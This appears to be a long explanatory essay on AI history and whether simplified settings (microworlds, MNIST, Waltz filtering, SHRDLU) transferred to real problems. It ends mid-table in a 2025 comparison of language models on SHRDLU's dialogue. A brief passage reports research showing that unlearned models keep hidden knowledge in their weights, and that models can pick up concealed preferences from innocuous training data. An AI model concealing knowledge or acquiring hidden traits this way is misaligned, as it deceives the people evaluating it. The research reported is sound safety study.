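# When simplified research settings transferred to the real problem in AI history

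## What simplified research settings are and what it means for a result to transfer

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often study an easier version of a problem, hoping the answer will help with the real one. They have written programs that stack toy blocks as a step towards robots that plan, programs that play board games as a step towards general reasoning, and programs that pose as customers to train a chatbot before it serves real ones. From the 1960s to the present, solving the easier problem has only sometimes helped them solve the real one. This record is relevant to a current argument about aligning AI with human wishes. Some proposals assume a single user whose judgement stays reliable, and Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, suggested in 2018 that solving this easier problem might build the tools for the full one.

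A simplified setting is a version of a problem from which researchers have deliberately removed some difficulty so they can study the rest. A simplifying assumption is something they take as given, such as that the program has all the relevant information, or that someone has already chosen the score it should optimize. A result transfers when researchers can use it on the real problem.

Researchers simplify mostly for practical reasons. Real robots break, real customers lose patience, and researchers can't repeat the same conditions with either while changing one variable. Small problems also take very little computing time. *Omniscaling to MNIST*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, comes with code that trains 256 networks to read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small images. Training them all, with ten passes through the data each, takes 15 seconds on a single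 graphics processor. A small problem usually has a clear score, too. Researchers need one for a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score for comparing systems. They need one even more for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward and can't start until someone has supplied that reward. Games already have a score that can serve as the reward.

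### The microworld

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave an early and unusually candid defence of simplification. They used the term "micro-world" for a small, fully described artificial world, such as a table of blocks, in which a program reasons, talks or acts. Their request for military research money, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970), devoted part of a section to the idea. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) explained the reasoning behind it a year later.

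They asked the reader to picture an engineer analysing a physical system. The engineer starts with an idealized model that has perfectly rigid bodies, no friction, and forces that obey Hooke's law (the force grows in proportion to the stretch). The equations give infinite resistance to disturbance at one frequency, which is impossible in a real object. The engineer knows from experience that this means the real system has an interesting resonance somewhere nearby, so he or she builds a second model, with damping and coupling added, and studies it only near that frequency. The engineer knows the second model is probably very bad elsewhere, since its bodies are still perfectly rigid. Near the suspicious frequency, the infinity may now become a pair of finite resonances close together.

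An engineer can use a false model because they know how it is false. That knowledge is not part of the model, and engineers built it up over a long time. Minsky and Papert admitted that they had no equivalent for programs. They called the microworld a "fairyland" in which almost every statement would be literally false of the real world, and they said that a central problem for AI was to use such models "without being misled by their incompatibility with literal truth". They planned to build a collection of microworlds, each with its own small but complete problem-solver, and "ultimately to learn how to knit them together". When people asked why the laboratory worked on special problems like machine vision instead of general intelligence, Minsky and Papert answered that a young science does best by understanding a few particular problems very deeply.

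In the same report, Minsky and Papert warned that theorem-proving programs did a presentable job as long as the problem was simple and the body of knowledge restricted, but ground to "an exponential stop" when researchers relaxed the restrictions.

*Android Linguistics* (Donahue, 2021) traces the microworld idea to two student projects: SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversation about a table of blocks, and Eugene Charniak's attempt to make a program understand children's stories. In one of Charniak's stories, Janet needs money, gets her piggy bank, shakes it, and finally gets a nickel. The reader has to infer that the nickel came out of the bank, from knowing that people keep money in piggy banks, that shaking gets it out, that a silent bank is usually empty, and many other such facts that Charniak listed. SHRDLU only needed to know about its table of blocks, but the knowledge needed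 to understand even this story of four short sentences had no such limit.

### Four things that can transfer

People who argue over whether a simplified setting "worked" often mean different things. Sometimes the system itself transfers, as when engineers train a controller in a physics simulator and then load it into a physical robot. In other cases only the method transfers. Experiments on MNIST helped establish Adam, a rule for adjusting a neural network's weights, and engineers went on to use it for far larger networks. The way of stating the problem can also transfer. Researchers spent decades describing games as a series of actions followed by a reward, and later described the training of chatbots in the same terms.

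Lastly, a way of measuring progress can transfer. According to *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, a block-stacking puzzle called Sussman's anomaly was for many years the leading test for planning programs. When researchers tired of blocks, they kept using shared test problems and called for new ones.

These differ greatly in usefulness. A robot company wants the controller, and a good formulation alone won't meet its needs. A measure of progress can even do harm if the score rises for the wrong reason. *Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019) gives the example of visual question answering, a benchmark in which a program answers questions about pictures. Researchers soon found that programs could score competitively without the pictures because the questions contained so many clues to the answers, and other researchers then had to rebuild the data.

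### Tileworld and the burden of proof

By 1990 planning researchers had more dynamic small worlds. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated robot that scores points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid while its surroundings change unpredictably. Tileworld is a test bed, an environment for running experiments. Experimenters can adjust both the world and how the robot decides what to think about and when, then see which combinations do best. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the right strategy would depend largely on the environment.

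Steve Hanks, another planning researcher, argued that agents of this kind were not significant progress in themselves. He did so in an article written with Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen for *AI Magazine* (Vol. 14 No. 4, 1993), so the dispute over Tileworld was partly between co-authors. Cohen (1995) quotes the core of Hanks's argument in *Ecological Validity*, a section of his book on experimental methods. Hanks looked at two sets of Tileworld experiments and listed ways in which they were simplified. Among the simplifications, the robot had at most four basic actions and did not have to reason about their indirect effects. It had complete, perfect information about the world without spending any resources to get it. Its goals all had the same form and did not interact strongly. The planning algorithm was feasible only because the test bed was so simple.

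Hanks thought a Tileworld result could still matter if it informed or constrained the design of a more interesting agent. But someone has to argue that it does, and he said that argument depends on whether researchers can study certain aspects of the world in isolation and find principles that still apply when the simplifying assumptions are removed. Suppose experiments in Tileworld show that a robot should stick to its plan when the world changes slowly. If looking around takes time, or a half-finished plan leaves a mess behind, how firmly the robot should stick to its plan may be quite different, and the lesson would then apply only to Tileworld.

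Schlangen, writing about language research a quarter of a century later, states the same assumption more exactly. Suppose a task T requires a set of capabilities C(T), and C(L) is the set of everything a competent speaker can do. Researchers who present T as a step towards language are claiming that C(T) lies inside C(L). They may also claim separability, which means that the capabilities in C(T) can be cleanly separated from the rest of C(L), so that a solution fitted closely to T does not harm the rest. They may also claim exhaustivity, which means that T involves every aspect of each capability it requires, so that a model of the capability built for T would work in any other task that needs it. Without exhaustivity, they have modelled the capability only "as required by T".

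Schlangen points out that simulated worlds need their own separability claim, because the plan to combine them supposes that competence in the whole world can be divided into parts. How much this matters varies greatly with what is being simulated. A simulator can model chess or Go completely, so it leaves out nothing about the real game. Nobody can completely model the inside of a house as a moving agent perceives it, since the agent's own body is arguably part of what needs modelling.

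Cohen accepted the objection without giving up on experiments. He cited Hanks alongside the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained in 1976 that laboratory displays that flash an image for a tiny fraction of a second, unconnected to anything before or after, may reveal little about ordinary seeing. Cohen conceded that books like his own encourage well-designed experiments that can be "utterly vacuous". He advised starting from a research question that other people also want answered. This is good advice, but it doesn't remove the burden Hanks described, because the answer to an excellent question can still hold only in Tileworld.

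### The case for testing on digits

*Omniscaling to MNIST* puts much more trust in small settings. It argues that future AI may look very different from today's, so a method that will scale up to it should also work on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. Under this rule, researchers drop an idea if it fails on MNIST and try a more realistic experiment if it works. Besides saving time, the rule is meant to guard against ideas that work only because of some accident of present-day language models. The main evidence is a list of techniques that MNIST experiments helped to establish, including convolutional networks (the standard design for image recognition for many years) and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Three of the author's own projects also relied on MNIST.

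One of them dealt with unlearning, which means training a model to appear ignorant of something it knows. The author's colleagues trained a digit network to keep 0 and 1 and forget the other eight digits, until its outputs almost matched those of a network that had never seen those eight. But it was much easier to retrain on the eight digits than the other network was, so the information was still in its weights. The finding transferred to language models, where experiments took far longer to run but showed essentially the same thing.

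The work on subliminal learning went in the opposite direction, from large language models to a simplified setting. Researchers had found that training GPT-4, a large language model, on unremarkable sequences of numbers from a GPT model could give it a preference for a particular animal. They worried that they were fooling themselves or had found a quirk of language models, so they built a toy version with digit classifiers. In the first version, a network picked up a bias towards answering 0, and in a later one, a network picked up the ability to classify all ten digits. The researchers used the toy version to show that the result was general, which is a real use of a simplified setting, but it remains unclear whether work on digits alone would have led anyone to the discovery.

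The author rejects the assumption behind the rule. Effective learning methods exploit the structure of their domain, and large language models exploit features of natural language, such as sparseness and diversity, that digit images lack. Some properties appear only at scale, so researchers cannot use a digit classifier to study AI systems that do AI research. The author also acknowledges that many celebrated MNIST results now look irrelevant to understanding language models, and that some researchers may have fitted their ideas too closely to the toy problem.

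A reader who replied to the essay went further, arguing that MNIST is so easy that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, can solve it, and that networks trained on it often do nothing interesting. Researchers who follow the rule will therefore discard many good ideas whose benefits appear only on slightly harder problems, and keep others that work only on easy data. Discarding good ideas is the more serious error, because researchers will catch a bad idea in the next experiment but won't test a discarded one again. The reader suggests using somewhat harder image collections, on which a network still trains in seconds.

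The essay differs from Hanks in temperament, but it ends up asking nearly the same questions: what structure does a method exploit, and how likely is that structure to exist in the systems that matter?

### Why verdicts are hard

History is a poor guide to how often such arguments are right, because successful ideas get names and textbook chapters and failed ones usually don't. We can list the techniques that were tried on MNIST before coming into general use, but nobody has a list of those that worked on its digits and nowhere else, so we can't work out a success rate. Researchers forget even failures that others once diagnosed. Katz and colleagues (2025), in a position paper on planning with language models, complain that much recent work repeats errors the planning community had already made and dealt with.

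Researchers are often slow to credit a result. DENDRAL, a Stanford program, used extensive chemical knowledge to interpret mass-spectrometer readings for chemists. It clearly worked, but Joshua Lederberg, who helped to build it, recalled a "nagging question" about whether the team was learning anything about artificial intelligence from it. Donahue reports that Raj Reddy, a president of the field's main American association, found the program mystifying at first and only later considered it an important contribution. Researchers can also be too quick to judge an approach a failure. Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher, observed in 1975 that his colleagues tended to embrace and then abandon approaches that nobody had clearly proved wrong, and he counted microworlds among them.

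In 2016 and 2017, researchers at Facebook proposed CommAI, a simulated world made of language in which a learning program would earn rewards for carrying out instructions. They blamed the failure of the first microworlds on the limited scale of the technology of the time. Microsoft researchers followed in 2018 with TextWorld, which generates text adventure games with any number of rooms and objects. If a revival like this succeeds, the reason may be the old idea or fifty years of better hardware, and if it fails, its defenders can say it needed a more powerful computer. Donahue argues that none of the revivals aspired in concrete detail to more than Winograd had already accomplished.

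Three narrower questions are therefore more useful than a verdict of success or failure. The first is what researchers removed, and the answer should be as specific as Hanks's list for Tileworld. The second is what survived when the difficulty came back, which could be the system, the method, the way of stating the problem, or the way of measuring progress. The third is why it survived. This is the hardest question, because a good answer has to name something the small and large problems had in common and show that faster computers alone would not have produced the same result.

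## Interpreting line drawings of blocks

Many early computer vision researchers started with line drawings of blocks. Their programs had to work out the solid shapes of flat-faced objects, such as cubes and wedges on a table, from a drawing. People do this at a glance, but a line on paper doesn't show depth. The same line could be the near edge of a cube, the inside corner of a step, or the place where one block hides part of another.

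Line drawings of blocks left out most of what a camera records, including colour, texture and gradual shading, and the objects had no curved surfaces. Researchers usually also assumed that exactly three faces met at every corner, that the drawing contained every visible edge and no stray lines, and that no two edges lined up by accident. A person or another program first had to extract these clean lines from a photograph. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows* (1972), David Waltz justified starting from the drawing partly by introspection, saying he did not feel that seeing reality and seeing line drawings were very different.

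The earliest programs, such as Larry Roberts's of 1963, compared the picture with stored descriptions of particular objects. Adolfo Guzman's SEE, finished at MIT in 1968, could handle unfamiliar objects because it used only the junctions where lines meet. Each kind of junction gave evidence about which regions belonged to the same body, and rules of thumb settled conflicts in the evidence. Waltz admired the program's simplicity but thought it had very little understanding of the world. Guzman had given each kind of junction a single interpretation, in effect the most probable one, so SEE failed badly on objects with holes and was useless on scenes with shadows. It also returned some grouping for any drawing, including drawings of impossible objects.

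### Eighteen legal junctions

In 1971 David Huffman in the United States and Max Clowes in Britain independently published a better method. They asked what kind of edge each line stood for, and replaced Guzman's probabilities with definite rules.

A line is convex if the faces on its two sides meet in a ridge, like the outer edges of a box. It is concave if they meet in a valley, as a wall meets the floor. It is occluding if only one of the two faces is visible and hides whatever lies behind it. An occluding line also has a direction, with the nearer surface on the right as you travel along it. Each line therefore has four possible labels: convex, concave, and occluding in either direction.

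Lines meet in four kinds of junction. Two lines make an L. Three lines make a fork if they spread out like a Y, an arrow if two barbs slope back on either side of a shaft, and a T if one line ends against the middle of another. With four labels per line, an L could have 4 × 4 = 16 labellings and each of the others 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, but nearly all of them are physically impossible.

| Junction | Conceivable labellings | Possible labellings |
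|---|---|---|
| L | 16 | 6 |
| Fork | 64 | 5 |
| Arrow | 64 | 3 |
| T | 64 | 4 |
| Total | 208 | 18 |

The small numbers come from an argument of Huffman's. Three planes crossing at a point divide the space around it into eight parts, and the type of corner depends on which parts are solid. If only one part is solid, as at the corner of a cube, an observer can stand in any of the seven empty parts. From the part directly opposite the solid one, all three faces show, and the junction is a fork with three convex lines. From three of the other parts, two faces show, and the junction is an arrow with a convex shaft and occluding barbs. From the last three, only one face shows, and the junction is an L with two occluding lines. If seven parts are solid, as at the corner of a room, the observer can stand only in the empty part and sees a fork with three concave lines. Corners with three or five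 solid parts supply the remaining Ls, forks and arrows. A T forms where one edge disappears behind another rather than at a corner, so its crossbar always occludes and its stem can have any of the four labels.

### A cube by hand

The usual drawing of a cube seen from above, with the top and two sides showing, has nine lines and seven junctions. A fork sits in the middle, and three arrows alternate with three Ls around the six-sided outline. Norvig (1991) lists all eighteen legal junction labellings in *waltz.lisp*, a short teaching program, and these are enough to label the cube by hand. Choosing one labelling for each junction without comparing neighbours gives 5 × 3³ × 6³ = 29,160 combinations.

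Each line of the fork is also the shaft of an arrow, and a shaft can only be convex or concave. This rules out the three of the fork's five labellings that contain occluding lines, leaving the two in which its lines are all convex or all concave.

Each arrow on the cube's outline has three legal labellings: convex barbs with a concave shaft, concave barbs with a convex shaft, or occluding barbs with a convex shaft. Occluding barbs must run clockwise round the cube, since the cube has to be on their right. Each L joins a barb of one arrow to a barb of another. If one line of an L is convex, the catalogue requires the other to be occluding, and here it would have to run anticlockwise. No legal arrow labelling includes such a barb, so no line of the outline can be convex. This rules out the labelling with convex barbs, the only one with a concave shaft. The three shafts, which form the fork,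 must therefore all be convex.

Each arrow still has two labellings and each L has three, which makes 216 combinations. Comparing neighbours again rules out no more labellings, so narrowing them further takes a little trial and error. An L can't have two concave lines, and every pair of arrows shares an L, so at most one arrow can have concave barbs. That leaves four correct readings of the drawing. The cube may be floating in the air, resting on a table, or stuck to a wall on its left or its right. If somebody marks one of the bottom lines as concave, because the cube is on a table, only one reading remains.

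### Waltz's filter

Huffman and Clowes had searched for consistent labellings by trying one junction after another and backing up at each contradiction. The time this tree search took typically grew exponentially with the size of the picture. Waltz's colleague Mark Dowson wrote a program of this kind, but it needed huge amounts of computer memory for even the simplest scenes and produced many labellings that differed by only a line or two.

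Waltz seemed to be making this worse. He wanted to put back some of what the simplified drawings left out, starting with shadows. He added labels for shadow edges and for cracks between touching blocks, and he recorded whether each region was lit, lay in a shadow, or faced away from the light. The number of line labels rose above fifty. A fork now had almost 3,000 possible labellings, even before he considered which way the surfaces faced. He still expected to use a tree search, but he decided to write a filter to run first and clear away the clutter. It worked like this:

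1. Give every junction the full list of labellings for its type, and strike out any that local clues exclude, such as which of two regions is brighter.
2. Take one labelling from a junction's list. For each neighbouring junction, check whether some labelling on its list gives the same label to the line between them. If a neighbour has none, delete the labelling for good.
3. Whenever a junction loses a labelling, check its neighbours again, since some of theirs may have depended on it.
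4. Stop when nothing more can go. An empty list means that the drawing has no legal labelling; otherwise, search whatever is left.

The filter deletes only labellings that could never have been part of a complete solution. Waltz was "amazed to find" that on the first few scenes it left a single label for every line. In more complicated scenes only a few lines stayed ambiguous, and he couldn't decide some of those himself. The computing time grew in proportion to the number of lines.

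The filter worked well because the lists of labels were long. Each extra distinction lengthened the lists but created many more ways for neighbouring junctions to be incompatible. Waltz had tried for some time to merge his labels into a smaller, more manageable set, and gave up. Merging them would have made the filter less effective, as it was when he ran it on a simple drawing with an older, coarser set. For example, three of the seven coarse labels could occur on a line bounding the objects and the table, but only seven of the more than fifty fine labels could. A junction on this boundary has two such lines, so the share of label pairs that could fit there fell from about 18 per cent to under 2 per cent.

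Shadows made line drawings easier to interpret, although researchers had been leaving them out as a nuisance. Cooper (2001), in *The Interpretation of Line Drawings with Contrast Failure and Shadows*, later proved that shadows reduce the average ambiguity of drawings. A simplified setting can be harder than the real problem if the details researchers remove contain useful information.

### From junctions to timetables

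Nothing in steps 2 to 4 depends on blocks. The filter needs a set of unknowns, a list of possible values for each, and a rule for which pairs of values can go together. During the 1970s researchers stated this general form and called it a constraint satisfaction problem. The unknowns are called variables, the lists are their domains, and the rules are constraints. Waltz's filter establishes arc consistency, which means that every value left in a domain has at least one compatible value in the domain of each variable that shares a constraint with it.

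Suppose a workshop must sand, prime and paint, in that order, during hours 1 to 3, and each job takes one hour. Each job starts with the domain {1, 2, 3}. Priming can't be in hour 1, because sanding comes before it, or in hour 3, because painting comes after it. Priming must therefore be in hour 2, which puts sanding in hour 1 and painting in hour 3. The same procedure removed the convex lines from the outline of the cube.

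Alan Mackworth published a general algorithm for arc consistency, AC-3, in 1977. Mackworth, Mulder and Havens (1985), in *Hierarchical arc consistency*, report that its running time is at worst proportional to *ed*³, where *e* is the number of constraints and *d* is the largest number of values in any domain. The time therefore grows only linearly with the number of constraints, which agrees with what Waltz had seen on his drawings. Bessière and Cordier, in *Arc-Consistency and Arc-Consistency Again*, trace the technique to Waltz and describe two successors. AC-4 reduced the worst case to *ed*², and their own AC-6 kept that bound while using far less memory. By 1993, arc consistency was heavily used in constraint logic programming, where a programmer states conditions and the computer finds values that meet them. One application planned the chemical synthesis of peptides.

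Constraint satisfaction has spread further as a way of stating problems than the filter itself has. Scheduling became a standard use. Simon Fraser University's *Notes on Chapter 6*, for a course on AI, give job-shop scheduling as an example of a constraint satisfaction problem. Knuth (2025), in *The Art of Computer Programming, Volume 4, Fascicle 7*, describes another from car factories. Each car on an assembly line needs certain optional features, and the team that fits moonroofs, say, can manage only two in any five consecutive cars. The planner has to find an order that never overloads a team. In a 2005 international competition on this problem, however, the winning programs used local search, which repeatedly makes small improvements to a complete sequence.

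Waltz's drawings also suited the filter unusually well. Bessière and Cordier tested their algorithms on the puzzle of placing *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard so that none attacks another. Arc consistency deletes nothing there, because every square is compatible with some square in each other column, so the entire puzzle is left for the search. Most applications use the filter to shrink a search, often applying it many times while the search is running, and only occasionally to replace it.

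### Why photographs were different

Waltz hoped to extend line labelling to more realistic scenes. He expected no particular problem with cylinders and cones, and thought a program might handle furniture and tools by replacing each object with a simple flat-faced shape that enclosed it. But line labelling didn't become the standard way for computers to interpret photographs. Later programs mostly learned to recognize objects from large collections of example images, without first converting the images into labelled line drawings.

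One problem was missing lines. If two parallel surfaces of the same material receive the same light, a camera records no difference between them, and the edge where one hides the other does not appear in the image. Cooper points out that parallel surfaces are common in man-made objects, so a program that works from real images has to allow for missing lines. Waltz had included labels for the most common cases, but his program generally reported failure if more than a few lines were missing.

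Such errors also spread, because a deletion at one junction leads to deletions at the next. This is the filter's strength, but it means that one wrong junction can ruin a whole interpretation. Sloman (1981), in *An Introduction to Waltz Filtering and Constraint Propagation*, a teaching file, reports that Geoffrey Hinton called this "gangrene". Hinton's remedy, in work of 1976 and 1977, was to let a program violate constraints at a penalty and look for the interpretation with the lowest total penalty. Sloman connects that approach with ideas in neural networks.

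Curved surfaces caused a more basic difficulty, because the filter assumes that a line has the same label at both ends. On a curved object, a line can start as convex and become occluding partway along, with no visible mark where it changes. Researchers extended the catalogue to curved objects, but Cooper notes that it then predicts much less, because the label at one end of a line no longer determines the label at the other.

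Even a perfect labelling can show only that an edge is convex, for example, and not how long or sharp the edge is or what the object is for. In a later paper Cooper lists this among the limits of the method and judges perfect drawings of three-faced corners too unrealistic for most uses in vision. The method suited drawings that people made on purpose, such as designers' sketches, which show the edges that matter and leave out the shadows. Researchers who wanted to turn these sketches into solid models continued to work on it.

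In 1988 Lefteris Kirousis and Christos Papadimitriou proved in *The complexity of recognizing polyhedral scenes* that deciding whether a line drawing shows a possible scene of flat-faced objects is NP-complete, even if only three faces meet at each corner. This means there is probably no algorithm that solves every case in a time that stays manageable as drawings grow. Waltz's filter is fast, so it almost certainly can't settle every drawing. But the proof concerns the worst cases, and Waltz had shown long before that many ordinary drawings were easy. Missing lines and curved surfaces better explain why the method failed on photographs.

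### Were the blocks necessary?

Other researchers would probably have found the general problem without studying blocks. In *The Consistent Labeling Problem*, Haralick and Shapiro (1979) showed that scene labelling, graph colouring, Latin squares and the satisfiability of logical statements are all special cases of one problem. Several of these are much older than computer vision. Knuth observes that many groups independently arrived at the same or a very similar framework of variables, domains and constraints, but he also credits line labelling with influencing much of the early work on the subject.

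The argument that the blocks helped is stronger for the filter. Waltz didn't set out to find it, and he says it came from interacting with a running program, not from a system he had worked out by hand beforehand. The blocks gave him complete lists of legal junctions, which were so long that he dared not start with a search. They also gave him constraints so tight that the filter nearly solved the problem by itself. On the queens puzzle, the same filter would have deleted nothing, and someone who tried it there first might well have abandoned it.

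## SHRDLU and conversation about a table of blocks

Between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, built SHRDLU, a program that could hold a conversation about simulated blocks. Vision researchers in the same laboratory were interpreting drawings of blocks at the time. He named the program after the arrangement of keys on old typesetting machines. A screen showed a simulated table with a box, coloured blocks and pyramids, and a robot hand. The user typed ordinary English, and after 10 or 15 seconds the program moved a block, answered a question, or accepted a new fact.

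In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) explained why he chose such a small subject. He gave the example of a sentence about Sam and Bill, who hoped to take some girls to the movies, "but they didn't have any money". Readers take "they" to mean Sam and Bill because they know that the person who invites usually pays. Grammar alone doesn't settle it, so a program that understands English needs knowledge of the world. Since nobody could give a program everything that a person knows, Winograd proposed "picking a tiny bit of the world to talk about" and giving the program thorough knowledge of that.

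Earlier programs had mostly avoided the problem. Winograd's *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974) described ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, which matched patterns of words. If someone typed "I am" followed by anything, ELIZA asked how long they had been that, so "I am therefore I think" produced "How long have you been therefore you think". STUDENT, by Daniel Bobrow, solved algebra problems stated in English, but it couldn't connect "the number of customers Tom gets" with a question about how many people buy things from Tom.

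### One command, step by step

SHRDLU had three main parts. A parser worked out the grammatical structure of a sentence, semantic routines worked out what its words and phrases meant, and a deductive system planned actions and searched a database of facts. Winograd made the parts work together on each sentence instead of running one after another.

Late in his demonstration dialogue, the user types "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The grammar allows two readings. Either the blue pyramid that is on the block should go into the box, or the blue pyramid should go onto the block that is in the box. At this point the box holds a blue pyramid and a blue block, and the pyramid is resting on the box itself. The program deals with the command like this:

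1. The parser looks for a phrase that names the thing to move. The first candidate it finds is "the blue pyramid on the block".
2. The semantic routines immediately turn this phrase into a small search program: find a pyramid that is blue and that a block supports.
3. Because "the" implies a particular object, the deductive system looks for one in the database. There is no blue pyramid on a block.
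4. The failure sends the parser back. It now takes "the blue pyramid" as the thing to move and "on the block in the box" as the place to put it.
5. The deductive system breaks the job into smaller goals. Before grasping the pyramid, for example, it checks whether the hand is holding something else, and if so finds somewhere to put it.

SHRDLU used the positions of the objects on the table to decide how to parse the sentence. If the blue pyramid had been standing on a block outside the box, the search in step 3 would have succeeded, and SHRDLU would have interpreted the same words as an order to put the pyramid in the box.

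The program also kept a record of its goals and used it to explain its actions. It answered a "why" question with the goal one level up, and a "how" question with the smaller goals below. In the dialogue, the user keeps asking why, and the answers go from clearing a cube to building a stack to "because you asked me to".

SHRDLU also used the conversation to work out what a phrase referred to. Near the beginning, the user says "grasp the pyramid", and the program replies that it doesn't understand which of the three pyramids the user means. Three inputs later it answers a question about "the pyramid", because it has just mentioned one.

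### What the closed world supplied

Step 3 works only because the database is complete. SHRDLU started with the colour, shape, size and location of every object, so when the search found no blue pyramid on a block, the program could safely conclude that none existed. When the user says that there were five blocks to the left of the box earlier, the program replies that there were only four and lists them. A robot in a real kitchen that can't find the blue cup on the shelf may not have looked behind the jug.

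SHRDLU had no camera that could make mistakes and no motors that could slip. Minsky and Papert's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972) describes further simplifications. Objects never rotated, so a position and three dimensions described each one exactly. An object's only support was whatever lay directly below its centre of gravity, so the program couldn't recognize that two blocks support a simple bridge. There were five colours, three shapes, and three basic actions: moving the hand, grasping and letting go.

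Winograd also supplied every sense of every word. "Contain" had two, since a box contains a block inside it but a stack contains a block as one of its parts. "Pick up" meant lifting if the user named one object and putting things away in the box if the user named several. Each noun had labels such as "animate" or "inanimate", so the program could answer that the table can't pick up blocks. When the user typed "steeple", which wasn't in the dictionary, the program stopped and reported that the word was unknown. The user then defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program built one. The definition worked because all the other words in it already had exact meanings.

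### Why it did not grow

The *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* listed the laboratory's plans to polish the language program, give it more powerful problem-solving, and work on story understanding.

Stories made it obvious how much knowledge was missing. In Charniak's story about a piggy bank, the reader has to infer where a nickel came from. Charniak's remedy was a "demon", a small procedure that waits for something to happen. When the story mentions somebody shaking a piggy bank, the program sets up a demon to check the next few sentences for money. If money appears, the demon infers that it probably came from the bank. Understanding the whole story would require more demons, all waiting at the same time, to infer what silence from the bank means and what its owner might want to buy. Winograd noted that interactions among demons led to many difficulties.

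Understanding other stories required knowledge of people's motives. In an example from *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension* (Charniak, 1972), Janet wants Jack's paints and tells him that they make his picture look funny. A child can guess that she hopes he will give them up, but only by knowing that people sometimes criticize things they want. Nobody knew how to tell when a list of such facts was complete.

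Winograd acknowledged the same weakness in his own program. In the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke," "it" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, but the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. SHRDLU's rules for pronouns relied mainly on grammar, rough categories of objects, and what the conversation had recently mentioned, none of which can determine what "it" refers to here. The hearer has to know what tools and polish are for and guess the speaker's intent. SHRDLU had only a very basic model of its user, which included, for instance, the assumption that people don't ask questions they could answer from their own earlier sentences.

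In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a report on AI research, after which support for the field in Britain collapsed. He discussed SHRDLU and concluded that extending its methods to a much wider subject "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion" (quoted in Hesse, 2025, *SHRDLU*). The combinatorial explosion is the way possibilities multiply when a program has to consider them in combination. A sentence of ten words with two senses each has 1,024 possible readings, and with five senses each it has nearly ten million.

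Lighthill was right about programs that try combinations blindly. Winograd told an audience in 1974 that systems based on formal logic had handled fewer than a hundred facts, and often fewer than ten. But SHRDLU's parser seldom had to back up, because facts about the table ruled out wrong readings early. Waltz had similarly found that making finer distinctions in his labels for line drawings left less to search. Extra knowledge can therefore shrink a search as well as enlarge it, if someone has supplied it in a form the program can use. Charniak's stories suggest that supplying knowledge in such a form was the harder problem.

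The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a more basic objection, that a microworld is not a small piece of the world. He argued that the parts of everyday life depend on one another for their meaning, so researchers can't master them separately and then combine them, which is what Minsky and Papert hoped to do.

SHRDLU's treatment of ownership illustrates his point. Ownership was the one property that Winograd left for the user to fill in. The user says that they own every block that isn't red, but nothing that supports a pyramid. The program then works out that the user doesn't own the box, which has a pyramid in it, but does own the blue block inside. Later it obeys a command to put the blue pyramid on that block, so by its stored rule the user no longer owns the block. Anyone who understands ownership knows that you don't lose a toy when someone puts another toy on top of it, but SHRDLU's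 world had no buying, giving, lending or stealing to connect the word with.

Another philosopher, John Haugeland, attacked the comparison with physics that Minsky and Papert had used to defend microworlds. *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) cites his 1985 argument that a simulated table of blocks is about as close to a real playroom as a paper plane is to a duck. Haugeland reasoned that a physicist who ignores friction leaves out something comparatively small that affects the result in known places, whereas researchers who ignore the complications of everyday life leave out what common sense is for.

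This is a strong argument against the plan to build understanding out of microworlds, but a weaker one against what researchers learned from them. Winograd's claim that grammar, meaning and knowledge of the situation have to work together doesn't depend on blocks, and his examples about the movies and the Coke bottle come from ordinary life.

### The demonstration and its defence

SHRDLU's reputation rested on a single dialogue of 44 inputs. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd recalled working through it very carefully, line by line. He said the program had some chance of answering a different question, particularly one close in form and content to a question in the dialogue. He had not tried to make a program that a stranger could sit down and use to move blocks around. He was under pressure to produce something he could demonstrate, and he thought AI had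 suffered badly from this pressure. He compared the results to "Potemkin villages", with too little behind the front to work more generally. Hesse reports a similar account from an interview with Winograd, in which researchers built impressive but fragile demonstrations and expected to extend them gradually until they were robust, but found this much harder than expected.

The dialogue was genuine, however. Winograd wrote in 1973 that it used no grammatical patterns added specially for it. He also warned that the surface appearance of a program's output can be deceptive, citing ELIZA and STUDENT as examples. SHRDLU's mechanisms were much more general than theirs, but an audience can't tell from a carefully prepared dialogue how widely such mechanisms apply.

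The essay *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* defends the researchers who drew large conclusions from SHRDLU. They knew how simple the program was, so when it performed so well, they could reasonably infer that understanding language was simpler than people had thought. Their proof of concept had succeeded in controlled tests, and they hadn't yet seen the approach fail in more general ones. If it had succeeded there too, people might now describe SHRDLU as an early AI that understood.

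This argument is persuasive about 1970. By 1973 the evidence was more mixed, since Charniak had shown what understanding stories required and Winograd had published a list of SHRDLU's shortcomings. Winograd later wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, a critique of the field, with Fernando Flores, and turned to studying how people interact with computers.

### The same dialogue in 2025

According to Hesse, the available source code for SHRDLU reproduces only part of the famous dialogue, and a version that reproduces all of it would be hard to find today. A scripted replay of the original demonstration still runs, with prerecorded text and movements.

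In December 2025 Hesse gave Winograd's inputs to several of OpenAI's language models. The models had SHRDLU's three basic actions and received the state of the table as structured text, without a picture. He also tested the replay and a student project's translation of the surviving code into Common Lisp, a later programming language.

| System | Score out of 41 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted replay | 40 | unknown | unknown |
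| GPT-5 Pro | 38 | $94.96 | 5 h 26 min |
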